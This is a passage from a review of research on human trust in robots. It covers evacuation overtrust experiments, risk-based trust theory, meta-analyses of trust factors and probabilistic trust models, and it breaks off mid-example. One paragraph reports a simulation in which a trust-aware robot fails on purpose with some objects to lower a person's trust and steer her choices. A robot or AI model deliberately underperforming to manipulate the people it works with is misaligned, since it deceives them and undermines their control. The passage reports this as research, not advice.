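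The researchers tried worse robots on 16 more people. Some saw the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. For six people, the robot gave obviously bad directions during the emergency itself, pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Most still didn't leave the way they had come in. Robinette's totals in R&D World imply that 11 of the 16 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. (A later paper by the group implies two refusals instead of three.)

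Following the robot was not clearly a mistake. The exit at the back was real, and the smoke was in the corridor people had come through. A robot that is bad at finding a conference room might still guide people correctly to a fire exit. The dark room is much stronger evidence of misuse, but only six people faced it.

A later experiment also found that people readily follow robots when an alarm sounds. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during another experiment, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants followed it. The study mainly compared individuals with groups, and also compared two ways of using robots as guides, so it provides little evidence about whether an earlier failure matters.

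### A theory of trust based on risk

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, define trust as a belief that another agent will act to reduce one's risk, when one has put one's own outcomes at risk. This is close to Lee and See's definition, but it replaces vulnerability with risk, which a robot could calculate. For an evacuee, the theory has four conditions for trust:

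- If she follows the robot, her outcome depends on what the robot does.
- If she goes alone, her outcome doesn't depend on the robot.
- Good guidance is better for her than going alone, and going alone is better than bad guidance.
- She believes that good guidance is sufficiently likely.

People's judgments about written stories mostly match these conditions. In one of the group's studies, 128 people read short stories about decisions such as hiring someone or making an investment. When a story met the conditions, 93% of answers agreed that it involved trust. When it didn't, only 66% agreed with the theory that it didn't involve trust. This supports the idea that the conditions describe how people use the word "trust", but it doesn't show how people act in a fire.

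To predict whether the evacuee will follow the robot, the theory calculates her risk:

risk = loss from bad guidance × probability of bad guidance

She compares the result with a personal limit, which depends on how averse she is to this kind of risk. Suppose good guidance is worth 12 points to her and bad guidance 0, so the loss from bad guidance is 12. If she thinks the robot has a 20% chance of guiding her badly, her risk is 20% of 12, or 2.4. If she raises that chance to 70% after watching the robot go in circles, her risk is 8.4. If her limit is 5, she would follow the robot before the failure but not after.

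That is roughly what happened on the screen. Wagner and colleagues predicted the same for the real building and acknowledge that the result contradicted their prediction. By their count, 27 of the 29 people who had seen a faulty robot followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who had seen one that worked well.

One weakness of the risk formula is that it leaves out how good the alternative is. Suppose smoke reduces the value of going alone from 6 points to 2. Following a robot with a 30% chance of guiding her well is worth 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points on average, which is less than 6 but more than 2. In the smoke, she should therefore follow the robot even though she expects it to fail. If 30% is too low to meet the fourth condition, she is relying on the robot without trusting it.

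The theory is also hard to test without measuring what people believed. Someone who assumed the fire was staged would see little risk in following even a terrible robot. The researchers didn't measure participants' risk aversion beforehand either. When asked about trust afterwards, 81% indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred their trust from having just followed it.

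### Urgency

Real smoke and a real alarm may have left people too frightened or rushed to think about the robot's earlier failure, which would explain the difference. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may be more likely to trust a faulty robot when they feel they are in actual danger. Wagner and colleagues suggest that adrenaline may focus people's attention on the most obvious route.

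However, fear probably doesn't explain why people followed the robot in this experiment. Participants gave the experiment low scores for realism, and some said they could see and smell the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. People followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

Time pressure could matter even without much fear. In the maze experiments, people chose whether to use the robot before the clock started, so they could take their time deciding. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people had to choose during a countdown. A simulated robot first led them to a meeting room by a needlessly long route. When the emergency began, it pointed towards one exit while a crowd of animated people ran towards another. When the robot gave no message, only 12% of people followed it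 and 78% followed the crowd.

A countdown therefore doesn't by itself make people follow a failed robot. It may make them follow the most conspicuous guide, which was the crowd on the screen and the robot in the real corridor. This fits the observation in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) that people in emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. An experimenter could test this by having a few actors walk to the marked exit in the real building. If most participants then left the robot and went with the actors, their willingness to follow it would have depended on having no other guide.

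### Authority

Georgia Tech researchers suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Its label and lights may have led people to think that the building's managers had put it there for fires. *The Development of Overtrust* also raises the possibility that people were glad to give the robot responsibility for the decision.

But the robot in the simulated emergency also had a sign identifying it as an evacuation robot, and about half of the people who had seen it fail rejected it. Nayyar and colleagues' 2020 experiment tested authority more directly by varying the robot's message:

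| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| A request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| A request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| A request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Each message group had about 60 people, and the group with no message came from an earlier experiment. A message that the robot was an emergency robot drew more followers than no message, but not significantly more than a simple request to follow. A message that the robot knew the closest exit drew twice as many followers as the simple request, and this difference was significant. That message was misleading, because the two exits were equally far away.

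Authority may therefore have contributed, but this is weak evidence that a title alone had much effect. Participants in the real building may have thought the robot had useful information because it was pointing away from the smoke. A follow-up could test the label's effect by removing it from the robot's side and keeping everything else the same.

### No other choice in mind

According to Wagner, few people in the real building noticed the exit sign, and most focused on the robot. They may never have considered whether to follow it, because they weren't thinking of another way out. Wagner and colleagues point out that their conditions for trust might not apply to someone who doesn't realise she has a choice.

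This is probably the best single explanation. In the maze experiments, everyone saw an on-screen question about whether they wanted to use the robot, which reminded them that they could refuse. In the countdown experiment, the running crowd showed them another way to go. In the building, people opened a door and saw smoke and a brightly lit robot.

It can't be the whole explanation, since participants had recently walked in through the other door and presumably remembered it. They may have considered that door and rejected it because of the smoke. To find out, a researcher could stop people a few steps into the corridor and ask them to name every exit they knew.

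### The experimenters in charge

Participants in the building knew they were taking part in a study, though not what it was about. Some explained away the danger as part of the experiment. If the fire was fake, following the robot was harmless and probably what the researchers wanted.

The online participants also knew there was no fire, but they had a reason to refuse a bad robot, because following it would make them lose the game. Almost all of those who had "died" in the first round vowed to survive the second. In the building, nobody lost anything by choosing the wrong exit. People who believe the researchers are keeping them safe may therefore follow a failed robot in a building but reject it in a game.

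However, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. A field study by Booth and colleagues (2017) also suggests that people defer to robots when they don't know they are in an experiment. A robot asked people outside a locked student dormitory to let it in. Wagner and colleagues report that individuals did so about 80% of the time when it looked like a food delivery robot. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. But opening a door is different from following a robot through smoke, and politeness may largely explain why people let the robot in.

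Later virtual-reality studies address this problem by making it very clear that participants can refuse to follow the robot. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, designed simulated fires and shootings in which a robot makes two obvious navigation errors before the emergency. The robot also tells participants that they may use any exit and has them practise by leading it out of a building.

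Holbrook, Holman and colleagues describe a version with a shooting in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023). The robot advises people to hide instead of using nearby exits, then tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the shooter. In a comparison group, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, so that the researchers can see what people do without advice. They report that participants took the crisis seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier real-world studies. If many participants follow the robot even after practising with other exits, neither obedience to the experimenters nor ignorance of the alternatives can fully explain why they follow it.

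### The screen and the building

The virtual-reality findings also suggest that more matters than whether the setting is virtual or physical. A headset surrounds people with the emergency, while the online participants were probably sitting safely at home. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. People reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed at random, and the study found no effect of having the robot in the room rather than on a screen. This wasn't an evacuation, but it suggests that a robot doesn't need a physical body to influence simulated life-or-death decisions.

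The evacuation experiments can't isolate the effect of the setting, because they also differed in their participants, the length of the deadline and how people made the choice. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* used a better design, testing 150 people individually with a fire alarm in matched physical and virtual rooms. A version with a robot could show everyone the same failure beforehand, then have the robot remind half of the people in each room that they could also leave by the door they came in through. If the reminder made people in the physical room as willing to reject the robot as those in the virtual one, the original difference probably came from people overlooking that door. If people in the physical room still followed the robot more, the smoke, the alarm or the robot's presence would be a likelier cause.

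## How much do these factors matter compared with the robot's performance?

The experiments on interfaces, awareness, co-location and danger used different robots, tasks and questionnaires, so comparing their results directly doesn't show which factor mattered most. A *meta-analysis* is an attempt to solve this problem by converting the results of many studies to a common scale and averaging them, usually with more weight on larger studies. For example, if a study of 20 people found an effect of 0.9 and a study of 180 found 0.3, the average weighted by size is 0.36, while the plain average is 0.6.

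Meta-analyses of trust mostly use two measures of effect size. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely trust varies with another factor. Its square is the share of variation the two have in common, which is about 12% for an r of 0.34 and about 1% for an r of 0.11. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If d is 0.71, a random person from the more trusting group has about a 69% chance of scoring higher than a random person from the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By convention, r is small at 0.10, medium at 0.25 and large at 0.40, and d is small at 0.20, medium at 0.50 and large at 0.80.

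### The analysis of 2011

Hancock and colleagues found 29 empirical studies of trust in robots. Ten reported usable correlations and eleven reported usable comparisons between experimental groups. The table gives the averages, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Factors | Correlations (r) | Experiments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| Robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| – its performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
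| – its other attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that the robot's performance influenced trust most and that the environment had only a moderate influence. The correlations support this ranking better than the experiments do. The environment's correlation with trust is a third as large as that of performance, but its experimental effect is two-thirds as large. The 95% confidence interval for that effect (0.23 to 0.71) reaches the estimated effect of performance.

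The article is also inconsistent about the environment's correlation with trust. According to its text, the confidence interval included zero, but its table gives an interval from 0.02 to 0.20. The difference hardly matters, because the table's interval is compatible with both an effect near zero and one twice the average.

The average effect of −0.02 for human factors looks like a mistake. It combines an effect of 0.01 for gender with one of −0.88 for age, which means that older adults trusted robots less. The average would be −0.02 only if the study of age had about 3% of the total weight.

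### What the categories contained

A longer report on the same work by Hancock, Billings and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (US Army Research Laboratory, 2011), lists all 69 correlations and 47 experimental effects. None of them concerns situation awareness, the operator's interface, or physical surroundings such as terrain, light and obstacles.

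"Environment" in this analysis meant the team and the task. Of the eleven environmental correlations, four concerned whether the robot belonged to the person's group, three culture, three communication and one the type of task. The eight experimental effects covered culture, communication and type of task. A low average for these factors therefore doesn't show how physical conditions, such as a lighting failure, affect trust.

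Averaging the effects of culture is also questionable, because they have no natural direction. More reliability should mean more trust, so a negative result counts against a positive one. But if Chinese participants trust a robot more than Americans in one study and less in another, culture may have mattered in both, and averaging the two would hide it. The three correlations for culture are 0.16, −0.07 and −0.34, which partly cancel out when averaged. In the experiments, one comparison of Chinese and German participants produced a d of 1.70, while the other seven environmental effects have an unweighted average of 0.21.

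Hancock and colleagues classified situation awareness as a human ability but found no usable effects for it. They classified co-location, one of the factors that Desai and colleagues wanted to add to trust models in 2009, as a robot attribute called proximity. Its four experimental effects are 0.37, 0.93, 1.13 and 1.45. Their unweighted average is 0.97, which is higher than the 0.71 for performance. The correlation of 0.03 for robot attributes includes no data on proximity.

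However, these experiments, like those in Li's survey, mostly involved social tasks, so they don't show how much an operator's trust would rise if she moved closer to her robot. The largest effect comes from the experiment with questions about health, where people gave the robot in the room higher trust ratings but disclosed the least to it.

The evidence for performance is also weaker than the averages suggest. The figure of 0.34 comes from 19 correlations. The six largest, from 0.48 to 0.86, came from two studies of automation other than robots, one about detecting deception and the other about pilots' opinions of their cockpits. The unweighted average of the remaining 13 is almost exactly zero. Only one of the two experiments on performance varied reliability, and it was a dissertation about decision aids. The other found that people trusted slower robot behaviours more than faster ones,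 perhaps because slow robots seemed safer rather than more competent.

Later experiments, including the slalom, leave little doubt that a robot's errors lower trust. But the 2011 analysis can't show how much they lower it, or how this compares with the effect of a worse camera.

Hancock and colleagues had to leave out some of the studies closest to the situation of the operator in the damaged building because they couldn't calculate effect sizes from them. These included a study of trust in a teleoperation system, Desai's master's thesis on adjustable autonomy and trust, and an account of the rescue robots at the World Trade Center. The meta-analysis might have come closer to that operator's situation if more studies had reported their data fully.

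### Later analyses

In 2016, Schaefer and colleagues extended the work to automation in general. They pooled 164 between-group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. For the comparisons, they used Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

| Factors | Correlations (r) | Comparisons (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Automation | 0.41 | 0.53 |
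| Human | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Environment | too few | too few |

In the 2011 analysis, human factors seemed to have no effect in the comparisons between groups. With more studies, their effect was almost as large as the automation's, which is a good reason not to give much weight to a low estimate from two or four studies. Schaefer and colleagues couldn't update the estimate for the environment because they had too few effects to calculate one, even after widening the search to all automation.

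*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 update, replaced "environment" with the broader category of "context" and found factors with significant effects on trust in all three categories. It also offered a new model of how they interact. These findings weaken any claim that only the robot matters, but they don't rank the factors, because significance shows only that an effect probably isn't zero. "Context" also covers conditions that may have opposite effects. Darkness, for example, could lower trust by causing errors or raise it by hiding them, and the average of the two effects could be close to zero.

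McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, sorted studies by what people had at stake. They screened 5,309 records from January 2011 to June 2020 and ended up with 21 studies and 36 effects. The overall g was 0.36, or 0.33 after they removed four outliers. They then estimated an average for each kind of vulnerability:

| What made people vulnerable | Studies | Average effect (g) |
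|---|---|---|
| Relying on a robot of uncertain competence | 7 | 0.49 |
| Giving a robot personal information | 4 | 0.26 |
| Risking money in a game | 5 | 0.26 |
| Being close to a large, heavy robot | 3 | 0.13 |

Of the four average effects, only the one for uncertain competence differed clearly from zero, and McKenna and colleagues recommend improving performance where people are unsure how reliable a robot will be. But the four averages did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.53), so the data don't show that this kind of vulnerability matters more than the other three.

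The averages also don't measure the effects of vulnerability, because each study put people in one kind of situation and changed something else, often unrelated to the category. The studies of uncertain competence, for example, compared a robot with a tablet, and a robot that looked away with one that held the person's gaze. Of the three studies of large robots, one compared two ways of planning a robot's movements, another compared a robot that was delivering food with one that wasn't, and none compared a large robot nearby with the same robot far away. The 0.13 therefore doesn't mean that physical risk has little effect on trust.

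McKenna and colleagues also calculated that, even with the outliers excluded, the effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.12 and 0.78. A designer who changes something about a robot could therefore reasonably expect anything from a slight loss of trust to a large gain, and would learn more from one experiment on that robot than from the average effect.

### How closely reliance follows trust

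These analyses are about trust, and nearly all the trust scores in the 2011 analysis came from a single questionnaire after the interaction. In the Army report, Hancock and colleagues warned that the studies asked people whether they would trust a robot in a risky situation without making them vulnerable to it. The results were therefore only weak evidence of what soldiers would do.

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) pooled results on how trust relates to reliance on automation. Across people, the average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Razin and Feigh found a much higher correlation, 0.63, between trust and the *intention* to use a system, which suggests that many other factors affect whether people who intend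 to use automation actually do.

The lowest correlation comes from Lee and Moray's own work on the pasteurisation plant. The three correlations that Patton lists from their 1992 article are −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17. With 18 participants, none is reliably different from zero, but they don't show that people who trusted the controllers more used them more.

Lee and Moray's later equation for control allocation can explain this, because it uses trust minus self-confidence. If one operator has a trust of 8 and a self-confidence of 9, and another has 6 and 3, the equation predicts that the second will use the automation more, although she trusts it less. Patton's own experiments support this. In a warehouse task and two experiments on detecting hostile ships, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Workload also mattered, and in the last experiment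 perceived difficulty influenced use.

Patton also found that people who trusted the automation more tended to watch it less, with a correlation of −0.31. This is consistent with the idea that trusting operators gradually lose track of what the automation is doing, but the figure is an average of only three correlations, from two studies with 35 and 6 participants.

In other results, trust seems to predict behaviour far better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which is about AI advice rather than robots, reports correlations from 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and how likely people were to accept the advice. People were also more likely to accept wrong advice when their trust was high and to reject good advice when it was low.

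The main reason for the difference is probably that *Adjust for Trust* grouped all interactions by level of trust before correlating the averages. Suppose people accept 40% of advice on average when their trust is 3, 50% when it is 5, and 60% when it is 7. The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But individuals with a trust of 5 might accept anything from none of the advice to all of it, in which case the correlation between people would be low. Grouping also combines differences between people with changes in one person over time. An operator's reliance may follow her own trust quite closely, even if comparing her trust with a colleague's is a poor way to predict which of them relies on the robot more.

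Trust and reliance also change at different rates. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, looked separately at experiments that varied the reliability of automation. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A factor that greatly affects trust can therefore change what people do much less.

In the slalom, by contrast, feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control with it, independently of trust. A meta-analysis of trust scores would not measure this effect, although it may matter more to a designer than a change in trust.

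### Why an important factor can have a small effect

A factor that affects trust only by changing the robot's performance will usually have a smaller correlation with trust than performance does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lighting correlates 0.5 with how well a robot performs, performance correlates 0.6 with how well the operator thinks it performs, and her opinion correlates 0.5 with her trust. If these are the only links between them, the correlations multiply. Performance then correlates 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with trust, and lighting correlates 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 with trust.

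In this example, lighting accounts for a quarter of the variation in the robot's performance, and installing a lamp may be the cheapest way to improve it. A researcher who compared the two figures might overlook this and try to improve performance without changing the lighting.

The effect of lighting can even disappear if the researcher's statistical model also includes performance. The model then estimates how lighting affects trust when performance stays the same, and in this example it finds no effect. That estimate is correct for the *direct* effect but not for the total effect. Heron and Lau avoided this problem by leaving task performance out of their main models, because their conversational robot's style of dialogue might have affected trust partly through performance.

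A factor's effect can be even harder to detect when it changes both the robot's performance and what the operator sees of it. Suppose a robot is right 90% of the time in clear air and 70% of the time in smoke, and the operator notices every error in clear air but only a third in smoke. Of the 30 errors in every 100 moves through smoke, she notices 10, so the robot still seems to be right 90% of the time. Her trust doesn't change, and an experimenter who measured only trust would conclude that smoke has no effect. But in smoke she overestimates the robot's accuracy by 20 percentage points. None of these meta-analyses pooled calibration, so they could not have detected such an effect.

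Effect sizes also depend on how much the experimenters changed each factor. Comparing a robot that is right 95% of the time with one that is right half the time should produce a larger d than comparing 85% with 80%. If researchers change reliability a lot and lighting only a little, reliability will seem more important, even if lighting in real buildings varies far more than a robot's reliability does in good light. A fair comparison would use changes that operators commonly face, such as a normal day's variation in each factor.

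The robot's performance is probably the single most important influence on trust in many settings, because people generally care whether a robot does its job. This is consistent with the 2009 argument that the environment changes performance and the interface changes how much of that performance the operator sees.

### What a designer can do with a list

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and machines, object that lists of factors don't tell a designer what to build. A designer who learns that the environment has an effect of 0.47 still doesn't know whether to add a lamp, a warning or a better map. Even a precise figure for "the interface" would cover many possible interfaces, including some that lower trust.

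They suggest starting from *interdependence*, the ways the person and the robot depend on each other to do a job. The designer divides the job into parts and asks, for each part, who could do it alone and how the other could help. Where the two depend on each other, the interface has to let each see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it.

Verhagen and colleagues (2024) use a four-step scale in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*: complete independence, complementary independence, optional interdependence and required interdependence. The tracked robot and its operator could be at several steps within one run. While the robot drives and she searches the video for survivors, they work on separate parts of the same job. In a narrow gap, either could steer alone, but they might do better together. At a closed door, they may need each other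 if she can recognise the handle but only the robot can reach it.

This approach works well for the robot that stopped in front of clear Plexiglas. Its operator could override it, but she depended on its sensors to know about the obstacle, so the interface had to show her what the sensors had detected. A designer could derive that requirement without measuring anybody's trust, and would find it much more helpful than the general claim that transparency affects trust.

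Hancock and colleagues offer the partial reply that designers can directly change a robot's performance and attributes. A ranking of factors can therefore help them decide where to spend money. But most designers already know that they should make their robots more reliable, and the ranking doesn't show them how.

Designers can use interdependence to identify what people need, but not how much difference each improvement will make. The operator at the Plexiglas needs to know about the obstacle. She may also need to know about the battery, the radio link, the route and the robot's confidence, but she can't watch five displays while searching for survivors. To choose which displays to include, the designer has to know how often each problem occurs, how many errors the operator misses without each display, and how much workload each display adds. These measure the same factors that Johnson and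 Bradshaw criticise, but in enough detail for a designer to use.

In the smoke example, knowing that smoke lowers the robot's success rate by 20 points would justify a sensor that can see through smoke. Knowing that the operator misses two-thirds of the errors would justify an alarm for collisions and wrong turns. Both would improve her calibration, but only the alarm would lower her trust.

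## How can a mathematical model of trust include these factors?

A designer choosing between a better sensor and an alarm would like to calculate how each would change the operator's trust and choice of mode. Lee and Moray's equation can't do this because it has no term for what the operator sees or where the robot is. Newer models treat trust as a hidden quantity that software can estimate from people's behaviour, and some can include these factors.

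### Handing over control as a bet

In *Measurement of trust in human-robot collaboration* (2007), Freedy, DeVisser and colleagues based a measure of trust on decision analysis, which compares options by their expected value. The idea is that handing over control is like betting on the robot, so an operator's choices show how likely she thinks it is to succeed. They tried the measure in two experiments on a simulated military task with a ground vehicle.

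Suppose a crossing earns 10 points if the vehicle succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, and the operator expects to earn 4 points on average if she steers by hand. If she thinks the vehicle will succeed with probability *p*, she expects 20*p* − 10 points from handing over control, which is more than 4 when *p* is above 0.7. An operator who hands over therefore seems to put the vehicle's chance of success above 70%. Repeating the choice with different stakes would narrow this estimate, and a researcher could then compare it directly with the vehicle's success rate, which most questionnaires don't allow.

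The calculation assumes nothing else affects her choice. But if she can earn 3 extra points on a second task while the vehicle drives itself, she should hand over control whenever *p* is above 0.55. A researcher who forgot the second task would overestimate her trust. The interface, her situation awareness and her distance from the vehicle don't appear in the calculation, and the surroundings matter only if they change the odds.

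### Inferring trust from interventions

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo) estimates a person's trust in a robot every few seconds while they supervise it. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) tested the model on 21 robotics researchers, who watched a simulated drone follow coastlines, roads and other boundaries and could take over the steering at any time. They pressed buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rated their trust after each session.

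OPTIMo doesn't settle on one value for trust. It gives every possible level between 0 and 1 a probability, and all levels start out equally likely. At each step it first shifts these probabilities according to the robot's performance:

expected trust = old trust + b + w₁ × performance + w₂ × change in performance

Performance is the share of camera images in which the software found a boundary to follow. For one participant, b was −0.0089, w₁ was 0.0153 and w₂ was 0.0029, and each step lasted three seconds. Trust therefore rose by 0.0064 per step while the drone worked perfectly. It fell by 0.0118 when the drone first failed and by 0.0089 in each further step of failure. At these rates, trust takes about 47 seconds to rise by a tenth of the scale and about 33 seconds to fall as far.

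OPTIMo then checks each possible level against what the person did. The same participant's chance of taking over was:

S(131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9887 × change in trust + 83.84 × new target)

S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. "New target" is 1 when the person has to steer towards a different boundary and 0 otherwise, so that a change of plan doesn't count as distrust. The formula gives a 99.6% chance of an intervention if trust is steady at 0.80 and a 9% chance if it is steady at 0.85. Suppose OPTIMo assigns these two levels equal probability and the participant leaves the controls alone for three seconds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher level rises from 50% to 99.6%. Button presses and ratings narrow the estimate in the same way.

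The large weight on change in trust means this participant intervened mostly in response to what had just happened. The formula predicts an intervention after a first failure even if trust was at its maximum, but almost no interventions when trust is 0.5 and rising. A log of interventions may therefore reflect the last few seconds more than the person's general opinion of the robot.

Xu fitted OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and predicted their ratings in the last five. The typical error was 0.16 with three-second steps and 0.12 with one step per session. An equation like Lee and Moray's had an error of 0.32 when Xu fitted it to each person separately, but 0.14 when he fitted it to everyone together and used a measure of performance that a robot wouldn't normally have. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only 7 of the 21 people, though five ratings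 per person is very few for such a test.

None of the four factors from the 2009 argument has its own term in OPTIMo. In the model, the robot's surroundings affect trust only if they change its performance, which the robot estimates itself. A drone that follows the wrong road with high confidence therefore gives itself the highest performance score, even while its operator watches it go astray. The operator's interventions can correct the estimate afterwards, but only if the operator notices the mistake.

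### A robot that plans around trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020) also let the robot use its estimate of trust to choose its actions. Their model is a kind of *Markov decision process*, which describes a task as a series of states. In each state the robot chooses an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. Software then looks for the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward in the long run. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the robot can't see part of the state, so it assigns probabilities to the hidden part and updates them after each observation.

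In the trust-POMDP, the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The task is to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or take over. The team earns these points:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
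| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people to learn how trust changes. The participants did the task online with videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. In the model, trust determines how likely a person thinks the robot is to succeed, and so how many points they expect from letting it try. For the glass, someone who puts the chance of success at *b* expects 12*b* − 9 points. At 60%, they expect to lose 1.8 points and have a 14% chance of letting the robot continue, while at 90% they expect to gain 1.8 points and have an 86% chance. They can't lose points on a bottle, so trust matters less there.

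The model's solution was to move the bottles first and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared this with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass, which was worth the most. Among 201 people online, those working with the trust-aware robot took over the can 54% less often and the glass 31% less often. Among 20 people with a real robot, they took over the glass 71% less often and never took over the can. Teams with the trust-aware robot also scored significantly higher in both experiments.

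These results show that starting with easy objects works, but they don't show that the robot needs to estimate trust. A robot that always cleared the table in that order would probably have done just as well. Including trust in the model improved its fit to people's choices only slightly, and the version with trust had an extra parameter for each object, which would help it fit better anyway.

The robot never failed in either experiment. In a later simulation, Chen and colleagues gave it a 90% chance of failing with the glass and allowed it to fail on purpose with any object. The software had the robot reach for the can first to test whether the person would intervene. If she let it continue, the robot inferred that she trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that she would take over when it reached for the glass. If she took over the can, the robot reached for the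 glass next. No one has tested this strategy with human participants.

The trust-POMDP has no term for the interface, situation awareness, distance or surroundings. It assumes that the person sees every success and failure correctly and that the robot's abilities stay the same. In principle, its state could include smoke or a bad camera, but every addition multiplies the number of probabilities researchers have to estimate.

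### Obstacles and a second task

The table-clearing robot could not ask for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *When To Seek Help*, gave a simulated robot this option and included part of its surroundings in the model. The robot collected objects from grocery shelves, sometimes with an obstacle in the way of its arm. A supervisor watched through cameras and could take over or let the robot try. The model has only two levels of trust, high and low, and the researchers estimated its probabilities from the behaviour of 33 people.

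| | Clear path | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's success rate | 97% | 75% |
| Person lets it try, if trust is high | 100% | 94% |
| Person lets it try, if trust is low | 97% | 43% |
| A failure turns high trust into low | 71% | 33% |
| A success turns low trust into high | 0% | 64% |

The estimates suggest that people forgive a failure more readily when they can see an obstacle, which the slalom couldn't test. The evidence is limited because each person saw only about one failure with a clear path. The difference between 71% and 33% is just under twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

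According to the model, the best policy was to ask for help only when there was an obstacle and the probability of high trust was below about 73%. In a test with 18 people, this policy earned a median of 84 points, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked. When there is an obstacle, an attempt earns 1.25 points on average if the person allows it and nothing if they interrupt, while asking for help always earns 1 point. Trying is better only if the person will allow it more than 80% of the time, which happens when the probability of high trust is above 73%. A robot that looked only one job ahead would choose almost the same threshold, so the benefit in this task seems to come from predicting when people will interrupt, with little need to change their trust.

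Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, added a second task, in which people kept a cursor on a moving ball while supervising the robot. Their formula for the chance of letting the robot try, when there is an obstacle, is:

S(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)

Engagement measures how well the person had been tracking the ball, on a scale from 0 to 10. With trust at 7, the chance that the person relies on the robot is 91% if engagement is 9 and 67% if it is 5. The same level of trust can therefore lead to quite different reliance, depending on where the person's attention is. But the model's weights come from only 11 people. Interrupting the robot also makes people worse at tracking the ball, so low engagement may partly identify people who interrupt a lot anyway.

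Both models include the surroundings, in the form of obstacles. The second also includes attention, but neither includes what the person knows about the robot's situation.

The model in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) comes closer to including these factors. Simulated people update their trust after each robot success or failure, and the size of the change depends on how transparent the robot is, how visible the task is, and the person's expertise and tendency to trust. Workload builds up stress, which makes people perform worse. The model has terms for the interface and workload, and one that resembles awareness. It leaves out distance, because everyone shares a workspace, and it keeps the robot's reliability fixed, so smoke or rubble can't make it less reliable. A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions, but only experiments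 with people can show how strong each effect is.

Even the direction of some effects is uncertain. In Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025), *PPTP*, 30 people took turns with a robot arm to build structures from blocks. They watched the blocks directly, through cameras, or through cameras with an upside-down picture. Trust and workload were both lowest with the direct view and highest with the upside-down picture. In the slalom, too, people with a worse view trusted the robot more and had a higher workload. But *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) cites an experiment with a missile-defence game in which a high mental load lowered trust. Perhaps workload raises trust when the robot takes over the difficult part and lowers it when the robot is one more thing to watch. A model with a single fixed weight for workload would get one of these cases wrong.

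Guo and colleagues used heart, skin and muscle signals and the quality of the building to predict whether trust was low, medium or high, and were right 81.1% of the time. Since trust and workload rose together, the software may have been detecting workload rather than trust. It would need testing on a demanding task that gives people little reason to trust the robot.

### The same robot over three stretches

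The following example combines imperfect awareness with changing surroundings. A robot drives through three stretches of corridor and makes 100 moves in each. The first stretch is clear and it makes 10 errors. The other two are full of smoke and it makes 30 errors in each. Three operators watch the same run, and each starts out expecting 80 correct moves in 100, which is her level of trust. After each stretch, her trust moves halfway towards the performance she attributes to the robot:

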